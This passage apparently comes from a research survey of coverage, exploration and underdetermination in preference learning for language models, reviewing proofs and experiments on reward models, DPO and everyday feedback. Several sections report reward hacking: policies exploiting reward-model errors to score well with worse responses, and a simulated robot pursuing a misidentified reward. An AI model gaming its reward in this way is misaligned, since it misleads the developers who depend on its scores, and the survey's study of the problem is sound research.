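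Methods that skip the reward model need global coverage. The best known is direct preference optimization (DPO), which adjusts the policy to fit a fixed set of comparisons. Song and colleagues give an example with three responses, one of which the starting policy never produces. DPO can fit the rewards of the other two accurately and still move probability onto the third, even though it has no data on that response. Song and colleagues also prove a similar result for a related method, identity preference optimization (IPO).

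Local coverage is enough for methods that train a reward model with bounded scores and then sample from the policy while optimizing it. The samples show when the policy is drifting from the starting policy, and a penalty can limit the drift. Song and colleagues call these methods online because they sample new responses during optimization, although the methods fit the reward model only once and use no new feedback after that.

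Even when local coverage holds, the guarantee can be weak. The bound on the loss is proportional to C√ε, where ε is the reward model's average squared error on the starting policy's responses. If the trained policy can give some response 1,000 times as often as the starting policy did, C is at least 1,000. A typical error (√ε) of 0.1 then gives a bound on the order of 100.

More importantly, both conditions concern the variety of responses, not of prompts. They apply only to prompts that can arrive, and the guarantees are for the average over those prompts. In the version of the Das example with 90% agreement, suppose the starting policy gives each response half the time. Global coverage then holds with C = 2, which is about the best possible value, but a learner that keeps its weights small still misranks the unusual prompt.

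*Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) uses a condition closer to persistent excitation. Its proof that ordinary online training converges assumes that the features vary in every direction. A feature that varies on only one prompt in 10,000 barely meets this assumption.

### Why lopsided choices teach little

Even when the responses differ, the comparison may provide little information. A choice with probability 0.99 carries only about one twenty-fifth as much information as an even one, because the logistic curve flattens out. A response whose reward is higher by 5 has a 99.3% chance of being chosen, and one whose reward is higher by 8 has a 99.97% chance.

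Suppose two good answers have rewards of 5 and 8, and people compare each of them 1,000 times with a bad answer whose reward is 0. The first good answer will lose about seven times and the second probably not at all. It takes many such comparisons to learn which good answer is better. If people compared the two directly, the better one would win 95% of the time, so a handful of comparisons would be enough.

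Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) state this as a general rule in *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration*. The error in an estimated reward difference is roughly the error in the predicted choice probability divided by the slope of the logistic curve. An error of 0.1 percentage points in the probability gives a reward error of about 0.004 when the choice is even, but 0.15 when one response's reward is higher by 5. When the reward difference is large, the reward error caused by a given probability error grows exponentially with that difference.

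Lopsided choices are still good evidence of which response is better. If 99% of people prefer the response that urges medical help, a single comparison will almost always identify it as the better one. How much better it is remains uncertain, and that matters when the reward model weighs medical advice against something else, such as brevity or a friendly tone. In the original Das example, the learner estimated from the 100 unanimous choices a lead of 18.4 on ordinary prompts, when the true lead was 9.2.

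How a method pairs responses therefore strongly affects how well it can learn the reward. *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* gives an example with one bad response and two good ones whose rewards differ by 2. The algorithm compares each new response with one from a fixed starting policy, which nearly always gives the bad one. Both good responses win almost every time, so the algorithm struggles to learn which is better. With probability at least 1/64, it stays at least 0.01 short of the best achievable objective for a number of rounds that can grow exponentially with the range of rewards. Both figures are lower bounds from the proof, so the actual probability and shortfall may be larger.

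Chen and colleagues saw something similar in an experiment with an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, using a reward model as the judge. They trained one version on pairs in which both responses came from the current policy, and another on pairs in which one came from the starting model. After three rounds, the first version beat the starting model 91.2% of the time and the second 89.4%. The gap was small, but the second version's rewards had hardly changed since the previous round, because it had already learned to beat the starting model and had little left to learn from comparisons with it.

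Deliberately seeking out uncertain responses does not always help. In another example from *Towards Efficient Online Exploration*, an algorithm favours two responses because of uncertainty about how they compare with a third, which is the best. It keeps comparing the two with each other, which does not reduce that uncertainty. With a probability of at least 16%, this too can continue for exponentially many rounds.

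Most deployed systems probably explore less deliberately than this. In passive exploration, the policy's ordinary randomness is the only source of variety. *Exploratory Preference Optimization* (Xie, Foster and colleagues, 2024) analyses an online version of DPO that explores this way, in a setting with one prompt and two responses. It proves that for some starting policies that rarely give the better response, there is a constant probability that every policy in the first ½e^(1/(8β)) rounds falls at least 1/8 short of the best achievable objective. Here β is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting policy. The policy fails to improve because people never see the better response in those rounds, although they would choose it if they did.

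The delay depends strongly on β, falling from about 134,000 rounds at β = 0.01 to 260 at β = 0.02 and six at β = 0.05. Values of 0.01 to 0.02 reportedly worked best for InstructGPT, an early OpenAI assistant, although its rewards may be on a different scale. The result also holds only if the better response is extremely rare at the start, so it is most relevant to behaviour that the model has barely learned before deployment.

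According to Chen and colleagues, all earlier guarantees for online methods, with passive or active exploration, require a number of comparisons that grows exponentially with the range of rewards. The examples above show that some methods can be slow, but an upper bound alone does not prove that a method is slow. Chen and colleagues' own algorithm regularly replaces the opponent with an improved policy, which keeps the comparisons from becoming too one-sided. Its bound grows with the seventh power of the range, which is a large theoretical improvement, but doubling the range still multiplies the bound by 128.

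### Which shortages more traffic cures

Some of these shortages disappear as comparisons accumulate. Suppose a fixed share s of comparisons is informative about some direction of the reward, and each of those adds at least c units of information. After T comparisons, the total information is at least csT. This grows without limit however small s is, and the standard error falls in proportion to 1/√T. The Das example is of this type, because the unusual prompt eventually appears.

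Classical results on linear regression show that imbalance alone slows learning but does not prevent it. As den Boer and Zwart recount, if the inputs are fixed in advance, the estimates converge to the truth if and only if the smallest eigenvalue of the inputs' summed outer products grows without limit. When the learner's own decisions affect the inputs, the known guarantee also requires the logarithm of the largest eigenvalue to become negligible compared with the smallest eigenvalue. A fixed share of traffic meets both requirements, since log T grows much more slowly than T.

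More traffic never helps if every comparison contributes nothing, because the prompts or the reactions never arrive or the responses never differ.

More traffic also doesn't help enough if the information it adds shrinks too fast. For example, if a policy becomes more uniform as it learns, so that each batch of comparisons provides half as much information about some alternative as the batch before, no amount of traffic can provide more than twice the information in the first batch. The seller who converges on an uninformative price has the same problem. Den Boer and Zwart solve it by forbidding prices within a slowly narrowing band around the average of past prices. The prices can still converge, but slowly enough that the total information grows without limit.

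There is also ambiguity that no amount of data can remove. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, point out that two different rewards can produce exactly the same choices. They consider data sufficient for a purpose if any two rewards that would produce the same data also produce the same result for that purpose. By this test, it doesn't matter that one can add a constant to the rewards of all responses to a prompt.

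*When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) explains that if people see everything that happens and choose between options according to the logistic rule, the full set of their choice probabilities determines the optimal policy. That set covers every situation, but everyday traffic supplies choices in only some. Users also may not see everything. If they can't tell that a piece of medical advice is wrong, collecting more of their choices won't reveal the error.

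In the version of the Das example with 90% agreement, whether the data are sufficient depends on which prompts the assistant has to handle. Weight vectors with a first entry of 2.2 all produce the same choices on ordinary prompts and rank the responses correctly. Their predictions differ only on the unusual prompt, so a developer can't detect the difference by testing the reward model on ordinary comparisons. To tell the vectors apart, the developer needs a comparison on the unusual prompt or on another prompt where the responses also differ on feature 2.

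## When varied users make deliberate exploration unnecessary

The seller who got stuck at an uninformative price treated every customer alike. If customers differ in ways the seller can observe, the price that looks best will vary from customer to customer, and that variation in price can supply the missing information. Several theorists have used this idea to prove that a greedy learner, which always does whatever currently looks best, sometimes needs no deliberate exploration. If an assistant's users meet the conditions of these proofs, everyday traffic may be varied enough.

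### How a greedy learner explores by accident

*Mostly Exploration-Free Algorithms for Contextual Bandits* (Bastani, Bayati and Khosravi, 2017) studies a decision-maker who sees a list of features x for each person, such as a patient's medical records, and picks one of several options. Option i has its own unknown weights βᵢ and an expected reward of x·βᵢ. The decision-maker observes only the chosen option's outcome, so the feedback is more like a heart on a single response than a comparison of two.

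Their central condition is covariate diversity. It holds if there is a positive number λ₀ such that, for every vector u,

λ_min(E[xxᵀ 1{x·u ≥ 0}]) ≥ λ₀.

Here λ_min is the smallest eigenvalue, and the factor 1{x·u ≥ 0} keeps only the people for whom x·u is at least zero. In other words, the people on each side of any plane through the origin must still vary in every direction.

With two options, a greedy learner's estimates define a plane that separates the people who get option 1 from those who get option 2. However wrong the estimates are, covariate diversity guarantees that each option goes to a minimum share of people, and that those people vary enough to measure all of its weights. After t people, the smallest eigenvalue of each option's information matrix (here the sum of xxᵀ) is at least λ₀t/4 with high probability, so the estimates converge.

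Suppose x has two features, each equally likely to be +1 or −1. Every person x has an equally common opposite, −x, and any plane puts at least one of the two on each side. Each side therefore has at least half of the total variation, so λ₀ is 1/2.

Under this condition, Bastani and colleagues prove that the greedy learner's total regret grows only with the logarithm of the number of people, the best rate any algorithm can achieve. The result also covers yes-or-no outcomes that follow a logistic curve. They cite a test by Bietti, Agarwal and Langford in which greedy learning had lower regret than a wide range of exploring algorithms on more than 400 of 524 public datasets.

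Diverse data can also protect minority users. Raghavan, Slivkins and colleagues (2018), in *The Externalities of Exploration and How Data Diversity Helps Exploitation*, measure how much the presence of a majority reduces a minority's rewards. The loss can be large in the worst case, but it essentially vanishes under a greedy learner when the data are diverse enough. The minority may still get poor answers in that case, but the majority's presence hardly makes them worse.

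However, covariate diversity is easy to break. It fails if each option also has a baseline value that is the same for everyone, because the matching feature equals 1 for every person and a plane can then put the whole population on one side. An option that looks worse for everybody then goes to nobody, so if that estimate is wrong, the learner never gets the data to correct it. An assistant could easily be in this position if, say, referring people to a doctor looked slightly worse than answering them directly on every prompt.

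The theorem also covers only two options, whereas an assistant chooses among a vast number of responses. With more options or less diversity, Bastani and colleagues prove only that greedy learning succeeds with some probability. The assistant's problem is easier in one respect. Each of their options has its own weights, but a reward model uses the same weights for every response, so feedback on one response also provides information about others.

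### Testing for variety before exploring

A developer may not know whether the condition holds. Bastani and colleagues therefore propose an algorithm, Greedy-First, that checks the data as they arrive:

1. It behaves greedily for the first t₀ people.
2. After each further person, it computes the smallest eigenvalue of every option's information matrix.
3. If that eigenvalue falls below λ₀t/4 for any option, it switches permanently to an algorithm that sometimes assigns options deliberately.

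If λ₀ is unknown, the developer can estimate it from the first t₀ people. Greedy-First achieves logarithmic regret whether or not the population is diverse. In simulations with two options and 10,000 people, it never switched to deliberate exploration in 1,000 runs when covariate diversity held. When the options had baseline values, it switched in 69 or 139 runs out of 1,000, depending on the distribution of the true weights. In those settings, pure greedy learning did very badly on average because it failed completely in some runs.

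A test on real patient data shows how this can affect a rare group. Each algorithm chose among three doses of warfarin, a blood thinner, and received a reward of 1 for the correct dose and 0 otherwise. The high dose was correct for very few patients. The greedy learner never prescribed it, so every high-dose patient got the wrong dose, yet it had the lowest regret of all the algorithms tested. Greedy-First detected that too few patients were getting the high dose and started exploring, which raised its regret. Bastani and colleagues point out that the exploring algorithms would have overtaken the greedy one with more patients, and that greedy learning would also do poorly if mistakes on high-dose patients were penalized more heavily.

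### When users' tastes cover the reward

Users can also differ in what they want from the same response. Gan, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Online Learning with Diverse User Preferences*, analyse options with several unknown qualities and users whose weights on those qualities are known. If every option is best for some users, total regret stays below a constant however many users arrive. If some option is best for nobody, total regret must grow logarithmically, because the learner has to keep checking that the option is worse. Their algorithm adds a bonus for uncertainty, but with diverse users the bonus soon shrinks and the algorithm mostly picks the option that looks best.

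Kang (2026), in *Personalized Alignment Revisited*, extends the idea to language models. The reward of response a to prompt x for user i is

rᵢ(x, a) = wᵢ·φ(x, a),

where φ is a list of features that all users share and wᵢ contains that user's tastes. The learner estimates both from everyone's comparisons. Each user's policy then favours responses with higher estimated rewards, while a penalty keeps it near the starting policy.

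Kang's condition requires users' tastes to span every feature direction that could change someone's best response. It holds whenever the matrix G = E[wwᵀ], averaged over users, has no zero eigenvalue. If the condition holds, the greedy learner's total regret is bounded. Otherwise, by Kang's theorem, regret is at least logarithmic for every learner whose response probabilities stay within a fixed factor of the starting policy's.

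Suppose the two features are warmth and detail, and every user weighs them equally, so w = (1, 1). G then has eigenvalues of 2 and 0. Response A truly scores 0.9 for warmth and 0.1 for detail, and response B scores 0.4 for both. Users prefer A, by 1.0 to 0.8. A model that swaps A's scores, giving it 0.1 for warmth and 0.9 for detail, predicts the same choices. For a new user who wants only detail, with w = (0, 1), B is better by 0.4 to 0.1, but the model recommends A. If half the original users had wanted only warmth and half only detail, both eigenvalues would have been 1/2, and the users' choices would have revealed the mistake.

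Until the new user arrives, the mistake causes no regret, because all the existing users still get their best response. This makes the second half of Kang's theorem hard to apply. The condition fails only if some candidate rewards come arbitrarily close to agreeing for all existing users but recommend different responses. But Kang also assumes that under every candidate reward, the best response leads by at least some fixed gap. If two rewards differ everywhere by less than half that gap, they must recommend the same response. Together with Kang's other assumptions, this seems to rule out the case in which the theorem predicts logarithmic regret. The lower bound of Gan and colleagues avoids this problem.

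The first half is only slightly reassuring about unusual users. If one user in 1,000 cared only about detail and the rest weighed both features equally, the smallest eigenvalue of G would be about 0.0005. That satisfies the condition, but the existing users' tastes would provide roughly 4,000 times less information about the neglected direction than about the common one. The learner must also know who made each choice, whereas a pooled reward model treats differences in taste as noise.

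Kang's simulation has ten users with 100 prompts each. Most of the regret came early in the 400,000 rounds, and then it levelled off. If the simulation drew users and prompts evenly, each of the 1,000 user-prompt pairings came up about 400 times, so none was rare. For every comparison, the simulation also drew one of the two responses uniformly at random, which is a form of exploration.

### How better responses lead to better comparisons

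Variety can also come from how a policy generates responses. Because training penalizes moving away from the starting policy, the trained policy keeps some probability on every response the starting policy can give. *Towards Efficient Online Exploration* and similar work add deliberate exploration, but *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) proves that total regret grows only logarithmically even without it.

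Kang (2026), in *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods*, goes further by judging only the response that the estimated reward ranks highest. On that measure, total regret is bounded when all users share a single reward. The bound can be very large, though actual regret may be far lower. With pairs of responses, the bound contains a factor of e^(8ηB), where B is the largest possible reward and η sets how strongly the policy follows the estimated reward. That factor is about 3,000 when ηB is 1 and about nine million when ηB is 2.

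This theorem also assumes a minimum gap between the best response and the rest. For the simulation, Kang generated random problems until the best of six responses led by at least 0.2 on all 20,000 prompts, which took 47 tries. On that problem, regret per round fell to almost zero well before round 100. Real prompts often have several equally good answers, which would violate the assumption, although confusing them does no harm.

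Kim and colleagues explain why it helps to keep collecting responses from the current policy. They compare how much the features of responses vary in each direction under the ideal policy and under the current one. The coverage constant C is the largest ratio of the first to the second, so a smaller C is better. If the current policy's weights are within a distance r of the ideal weights, C is at most e^(2r), which is about 400 at r = 3 and 7 at r = 1. A large enough batch of comparisons brings the weights closer to the ideal, which lowers the limit on C and makes the next batch more informative.

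Updating the policy during learning can greatly reduce the number of comparisons needed. Suppose C starts at 400, the weights start at a distance of 3, and the target error is 0.1. Ignoring constants and most logarithmic factors, a learner that uses only the starting policy's responses may need about 40,000 comparisons, while one that keeps updating the policy needs about 1,400.

These savings come from better responses to the same distribution of prompts. The required batch size is also proportional to 1/λ, where λ is how much the features vary under the ideal policy in the direction where they vary least. If a feature varies on only one prompt in 10,000, as in Das and colleagues' worst-prompt construction, λ is at most about 0.0001, so the required batch size is well above 10,000.

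Kim and colleagues can remove the dependence on λ, but only by changing the prompts. Their second algorithm draws half of each batch from everyday traffic and half from a designed mix of prompts and responses. The designed half ensures that the data measure every direction well, and the algorithm needs only two rounds.

### How much designed data can gain

Even where everyday data are imperfect, choosing the data deliberately may not help much. In *High Effort, Low Gain* (Chatzikiriakos, Jamieson and Iannelli, 2025), an engineer feeds inputs to a linear system to find out which of a finite list of candidates it is. The paper compares carefully designed inputs with random noise of the same average power.

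For each wrong candidate, a matrix W describes how well each direction of input distinguishes that candidate from the true system. When there is only one wrong candidate, the information from the best designed input is proportional to the largest eigenvalue of W, and the information from random noise to the average eigenvalue. If all the eigenvalues are equal, random noise is optimal. If only one direction out of 100 matters, the best design provides 100 times as much information as random noise.

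In their simulations, too, designed inputs helped a great deal with four candidates that differed in only a few directions, and much less with 20 randomly generated alternatives.

But everyday traffic, unlike random noise, does not excite every direction equally. In the earlier example, only 10 of 10,000 comparisons concerned urgent medical advice. An even random mix would have devoted 5,000 comparisons to it, and a design focused on medical advice would have used all 10,000. That design yields twice as many relevant comparisons as the random mix, but 1,000 times as many as the traffic. The result therefore supports random data only when the randomness covers the directions that matter.

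### What bounded regret allows on a rare prompt

The results differ in what they assume and in what they promise:

| Result | Fixed distribution of prompts or users? | Minimum reward gap? | What the guarantee measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bastani and colleagues | Yes | No, but close calls must be rare | Regret averaged over people |
| Gan and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Regret averaged over users |
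| Kang, personal rewards | Yes | Yes | Regret averaged over prompts and users |
| Kang, shared reward | Yes | Yes | Regret averaged over prompts |
| Kim and colleagues, everyday prompts | Yes | No | Error in the reward's weights |
| Kim and colleagues, half designed prompts | Only for the everyday half | No | Error averaged over everyday prompts |
| Chatzikiriakos and colleagues | No, the engineer chooses the inputs | No, but the list of candidates is finite | Chance of identifying the true system |

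A bound on total regret may seem to rule out serious mistakes on rare prompts, since regret per conversation must eventually approach zero. But a rare prompt adds very little to that average. Suppose a prompt arrives with probability q, and the learner's current answer to it is worse than the best one by Δ. Suppose also that everyday traffic provides no information about this prompt, but a single comparison on it corrects the mistake. The expected regret per conversation is qΔ until the prompt first arrives, which takes 1/q conversations on average. The total expected regret from this prompt is therefore

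qΔ × 1/q = Δ,

however rare the prompt is. With q at one in a million and Δ at 10, the average regret is 0.00001 per conversation, and the mistake lasts for about a million conversations. A bound of 1,000 on total regret would leave room for 100 such mistakes. The minimum gap doesn't help, since the best answer here leads by 10.

The bound does limit how many people get the bad answer. In this example, about one person gets it if everyone who sends the prompt supplies a comparison. If only one in 1,000 does, about 1,000 people get the bad answer before the learner corrects it. That may be acceptable for a clumsy email but not for advice about an overdose. The total also grows with the number of separate rare situations and the number of comparisons each one needs.

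Kim and colleagues prove a guarantee for everyday prompts that is stronger in this respect. If the learned weights are within ε of the true ones and no feature vector is longer than 1, the error in any reward difference is at most 2ε, even on a prompt that no user has sent. This guarantee applies to rare prompts if the reward is linear in the features and the features that matter for those prompts also vary in ordinary conversations.

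## Experiments that change the training prompts or test unfamiliar ones

An experiment could test whether the features that matter for rare prompts also vary in ordinary conversations, which proofs can't settle. Researchers would train two reward models on the same number of comparisons, one on narrow traffic and one on broad traffic, and then test both on rare prompts where mistakes are serious. Several experiments do part of this. Some change the prompts a policy trains on, some change only the responses, and others test a finished reward model on unfamiliar data.

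### More prompts for the same reward model

ByteDance tested whether a larger prompt pool produces a better policy. In *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Shen, Liu and colleagues (2025) started with one million prompts and added five million more, mostly from open-source collections. A model with about 25 billion parameters got the same overall test score, 37.7, whether they trained it on all six million prompts or only the original million.

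To find out why, the researchers looked at the scores on the new prompts. Their reward model compared each response with a reference answer, and a score of 0.5 meant that the two were equally good. The reference was a known correct answer for reasoning tasks and the best of several earlier responses for everything else, so it should have been hard to beat. Yet about 90% of the new prompts scored above 0.5. The researchers read the high-scoring responses and found that many were worse than the references and had scored well because of reward hacking. The hacking was more common and more severe at higher scores.

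They then kept only the lowest-scoring 10% of the new prompts, about 500,000, and added them to the original million. This raised a larger model's overall score on a harder test from 34.0 to 35.1. That model had about 150 billion parameters. In the smaller model, keeping 20% or 50% gave worse results than keeping 10%.

This experiment changed the prompts used to train the policy but kept the same comparisons for training the reward model. It shows that extra prompts are of little use when the reward model scores them inaccurately, because they give the policy more opportunities to exploit the same mistakes. Because those comparisons didn't change, the experiment can't show whether labels on a wider range of prompts would have produced a better reward model. A low score also doesn't mean that a prompt is rare or dangerous, since the prompt may just be hard.

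The harmful prompts seem to have been creative-writing and role-play prompts whose responses differed widely in wording. Shen and colleagues measured this difference across five sampled responses to each prompt. Their filter had removed these prompts, along with maths and logic prompts whose responses were very similar. Restoring the maths and logic prompts slightly improved the results, so they blame the creative ones. On creative tasks, the reward model could tell very different responses apart but gave similar responses almost the same score. This problem may affect products with a lot of creative writing in their traffic, such as WildChat, more than products like Copilot.

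### Real prompts against synthetic ones

In *Reward-aware Preference Optimization*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues at NVIDIA (2025) isolated the effect of prompts more cleanly. They trained an eight-billion-parameter Llama model with DPO, once on real prompts from LMSYS-Chat-1M and once on synthetic prompts. In both cases, the same starting model generated the responses, and the same large reward model ranked them in place of human judges.

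On held-out LMSYS prompts, the model trained on real prompts beat the starting model 70.5% of the time, compared with 67.3% for the model trained on synthetic prompts. On AlpacaEval, a public set of general instructions, the synthetic-prompt model did better, winning 73.3% of the time compared with 71.6% for the real-prompt model. The margins of error for the AlpacaEval win rates overlap, but the synthetic-prompt model's average score from the judge was also higher, by more than the margin of error.

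Training on the prompts that users send therefore improved performance on similar prompts and may have slightly worsened it on others. We would expect this if traffic makes a policy specialize, but the effects are only a few percentage points. The synthetic prompts were also a different mix that may not have been broader, and neither test focused on high-stakes situations.

Another experiment by Sun and colleagues shows that much can go wrong even when the prompts stay familiar. They trained a reward model on comparisons from the LMSYS prompts, then trained the policy against it, sampling new responses throughout. The eight-billion-parameter model beat the starting model only 57.3% of the time on LMSYS test prompts, compared with 78.6% when they used the judge's own scores as the reward. With the learned reward, the reward kept rising during training while the judge's score fell.

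The training and test prompts came from the same source, so unfamiliar prompts can't explain this failure. The policy had started producing new responses that the reward model scored wrongly. Online preference learning would try to correct these mistakes by collecting new comparisons on those responses, which the researchers did not do.

### Learning from users' complaints

Feedback mined from conversations includes real users' reactions as well as their prompts. *DRIFT* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) used a dataset of about 89,000 WildChat conversations. GPT-4 had found signs of dissatisfaction in 12% of them and signs of satisfaction in 5%. Meta's hearts, by comparison, appear on 0.1% of messages. These rates measure different things, but they suggest that users give far more feedback in what they write than through buttons.

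DRIFT turns each complaint into a training pair. It treats the response that drew the complaint as the worse one. The current policy then generates a new response, prompted with the complaint and an instruction to improve, and DRIFT treats this as the better one. No person or reward model checks that it is better.

Wang and colleagues also applied the method to UltraFeedback, a curated collection in which GPT-4 scores four responses to each prompt. The table gives results for two sizes of Qwen model after two rounds of training. WildBench measures performance on difficult requests from real users, and AlpacaEval measures the win rate against a fixed baseline model.

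| Training data | WildBench, 7B | WildBench, 14B | AlpacaEval, 7B | AlpacaEval, 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 48.7 | 55.1 | 37.7% | 36.7% |
| WildChat complaints | 51.7 | 58.3 | 46.6% | 45.3% |
| UltraFeedback | 50.3 | 59.3 | 40.5% | 48.9% |

Complaints worked better for the smaller model and curated data for the larger one. The larger model's WildBench result is slightly surprising, because WildBench's requests come from WildChat, which should favour the model trained on WildChat complaints. The two datasets differ in their prompts, their responses and the way GPT-4 judged them, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of using everyday traffic. But it suggests that such traffic can be about as useful as curated data for average performance.

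Increasing the number of complaints from about 4,000 to about 11,000 raised both models' WildBench scores by less than one point. The extra complaints may have repeated what the models had already learned from the earlier ones, or the method may have reached its limit for other reasons.

Wang and colleagues also ran a brief safety check using AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, and ToxiGen, which tests for toxic language about particular groups. Training on complaints didn't make the model more likely to comply with harmful requests or produce toxic text. This is some evidence on the third question, whether narrow feedback does harm where the stakes are high. But the starting models had already had safety training, and the check mostly shows that this training survived. It also doesn't test how the model responds to people who need help rather than a refusal, such as someone asking what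 to do after an overdose.

### The same prompts with different responses

Some of the benefit of varied data does not require new prompts. *SIMPLEMIX* (Li and Khashabi, 2025) kept the prompts and the number of training pairs the same and changed only the source of the responses. The model being trained wrote them in one version, a range of other models wrote them in another, and a third version mixed the two sources equally. A reward model again stood in for people.

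The best source of training responses depended on the task. Training an eight-billion-parameter Llama model on its own responses gave a win rate 5.7 percentage points higher on maths and 7.0 points higher on coding than training it on other models' responses, but about three points lower on creative writing and personal recommendations. A mixture of the two did best overall, with a win rate of 29.4%, compared with 27.3% for the model's own responses and 27.9% for other models' responses. In a second model with less prior training, the win rates were 20.6% for the mixture, 15.2% for the model's own responses and 14.2% for other models' responses.

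A deployed assistant normally collects feedback on its own responses, so it may miss useful alternatives on open-ended tasks even if its users send every kind of prompt. Showing users some responses from other models could help.

Unusual responses can also expose a reward model's mistakes. Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Fixing the Broken Compass*, sampled many answers to each maths problem in a set and looked at the wrong answer the reward model scored highest. For most problems, that answer had appeared fewer than five times among the samples. Common wrong answers rarely received the highest score. As the number of samples grew, the reward model's top choice changed from a right answer to a wrong one more often than the majority vote did.

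They suggest that reward models learn from a limited range of responses and judge unfamiliar ones badly. The counts alone don't prove this, because if most of the wrong samples were one-offs, a wrong answer picked at random would usually be rare too. As sampling became more random, the reward model's choices got steadily worse while majority voting stayed stable except at high randomness, which supports their explanation somewhat better than the counts do.

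The problems stayed the same throughout, so this is evidence about unfamiliar responses, not narrow traffic. It still matters for training because a policy trained to maximize the reward model's scores will tend to produce the rare wrong answers that the reward model overrates.

### An early warning from simulated robots

Before chat assistants became widespread, researchers had shown that a reward model can pass its test and still produce the wrong behaviour. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022), Tien, He and colleagues trained reward models for three simulated robot tasks. For each task, they used 52,326 comparisons between movements and generated the choices from a known true reward. They then trained one robot on the learned reward and another on the true one.

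| Task | Reward model's test accuracy | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding a patient | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

The feeding task shows how this happened. In most of the training movements, the spoon approached the patient's mouth from the front. Let d be the spoon's distance in front of the mouth in centimetres, with negative values behind it. The true reward includes a penalty for distance, which we can simplify to −|d|, but the reward model learned something closer to −d. Both equal −10 when the spoon is ten centimetres in front of the mouth, but when it is ten centimetres behind, the true value is still −10 and the learned value is +10. The robot therefore learned to move the spoon towards the back of the patient's head.

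Comparing two movements in front of the mouth can't distinguish these rewards, however many times someone repeats the comparison. The held-out test didn't reveal this underdetermination because the test movements had the same bias as the training ones.

The number of comparisons also makes the data look more varied than they were. The training data for each task seem to contain only 324 separate movements, since 324 movements can be paired in exactly 52,326 ways. Likewise, the 1,770 test comparisons are all the pairs among 60 movements. A product could have the same problem if it collected many ratings on a few situations.

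Higher accuracy didn't guarantee better behaviour. When Tien and colleagues added noise to the choices, some reward models reached 99.5% accuracy on validation data but led to worse behaviour than models that reached 98.5% with less data.

The robots faced the same tasks throughout, so the closest equivalent for an assistant is a lack of variety in its responses. The researchers also collected all the comparisons before training the robots. In an online version, people would soon have seen the spoon behind the patient's head and rejected that behavior. An assistant's users can reject a bad response in the same way only if the situation comes up again.

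### Reward models tested on other datasets

In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) measured how well reward models for language models transfer between collections of comparisons. They mainly studied training a strong model on labels from a weaker one, but they also trained models on the original labels. The table shows how often an eight-billion-parameter Llama reward model trained on the original labels picked the preferred response in three collections about helpfulness.

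| Trained on | Tested on HelpSteer3 | Tested on Anthropic Helpful | Tested on UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 79.3% | 61.0% | 73.5% |
| Anthropic Helpful | 67.8% | 72.6% | 71.5% |
| UltraFeedback | 71.3% | 64.7% | 77.3% |

On each test set, the model trained on the matching data did best. The model trained on HelpSteer3 got only 61.0% on Anthropic Helpful, where guessing would get 50%. Its margin over guessing was about half that of the model trained on Anthropic Helpful.

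Transfer worked better on harmlessness, where the preferred response is the safer or more responsible one. On the PKU-SafeRLHF collection, a model trained on the matching data scored 89.3%, while one trained on another collection, RAIL, scored 96.5%, although RAIL has less than a third as many comparisons. In the reverse direction, the PKU-trained model scored 81.2% on RAIL, ten points below the RAIL-trained one. Across the Llama models, training on one collection and testing on another lowered scores by an average of 8.2 percentage points on helpfulness and 1.7 on harmlessness.

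The harmlessness results are encouraging because they suggest that comparisons about one set of safety problems can teach a model about others. But every model in those tests had trained on comparisons about safety. Le and colleagues didn't train a model on helpfulness and test it on harmlessness, which would have been closer to learning from everyday traffic and then facing a dangerous situation.

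The lost accuracy also has several possible causes. The datasets differ in length, with prompts averaging 565 tokens (words or parts of words) in HelpSteer3 and 162 in Anthropic Helpful, and preferred responses averaging 389 and 56. They also differ in how responses were judged. People picked the better response for Anthropic Helpful, several annotators gave graded preferences for HelpSteer3, and GPT-4 scored the responses in UltraFeedback. Some of the errors may therefore reflect disagreement about what counts as helpful, which wider coverage of prompts would not resolve. Le and colleagues acknowledge that their tests can't separate these causes.

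### The same data can produce different reward models

The same experiments contain a more direct sign of underdetermination. In one part of the study, Le and colleagues trained the Llama model in several ways on the same HelpSteer3 comparisons, with the same labels from a smaller model. Three of these methods differ only in how they fit the data:

| Training method | Accuracy on HelpSteer3 | Accuracy on Anthropic Helpful |
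|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fitting | 75.7% | 54.4% |
| Extra reward for confident predictions | 71.9% | 61.0% |
| Penalty for drifting from the original model's internal representations | 77.6% | 61.2% |

The ordinary method scored almost four points higher than the confidence method on familiar data but more than six points lower on unfamiliar data. A developer who chose between them by their accuracy on held-out HelpSteer3 comparisons would pick the one that transfers worse.

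The models don't fit the familiar data equally well, so this is looser than the underdetermination in the proofs. But they were trained on identical comparisons, which left their behavior on unfamiliar data open, so the differences there came from the training method. The penalty doesn't always help. When the researchers repeated the test with a Qwen model, it improved accuracy on HelpSteer3 but reduced it on Anthropic Helpful, from 59.4% to 56.8%.

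### When the right response depends on the prompt

A reward model could also do well on common prompts by learning which kinds of response people usually like, while largely ignoring what the user has asked. *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) tests for this. Zhou and Li generate four responses to a prompt in different styles, then write a new version of the prompt for each response, so that each response is the best fit for one version. In an example about the meaning of "armed robbery", a terse, formal response suits a request for a precise legal definition, while a long, casual one suits a safety workshop for teenagers.

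A reward model that ignored the prompt would get exactly half of the pairs right. Each response in a pair is better under its own prompt and worse under the other's, so a fixed ranking is correct once and wrong once. Such a model would pick the best of all four responses a quarter of the time. The highest scores among the 24 reward models Zhou and Li tested were 70% on pairs and 49% on the four-way choice. The best models use the prompt, but they often fail to adjust their rankings to it.

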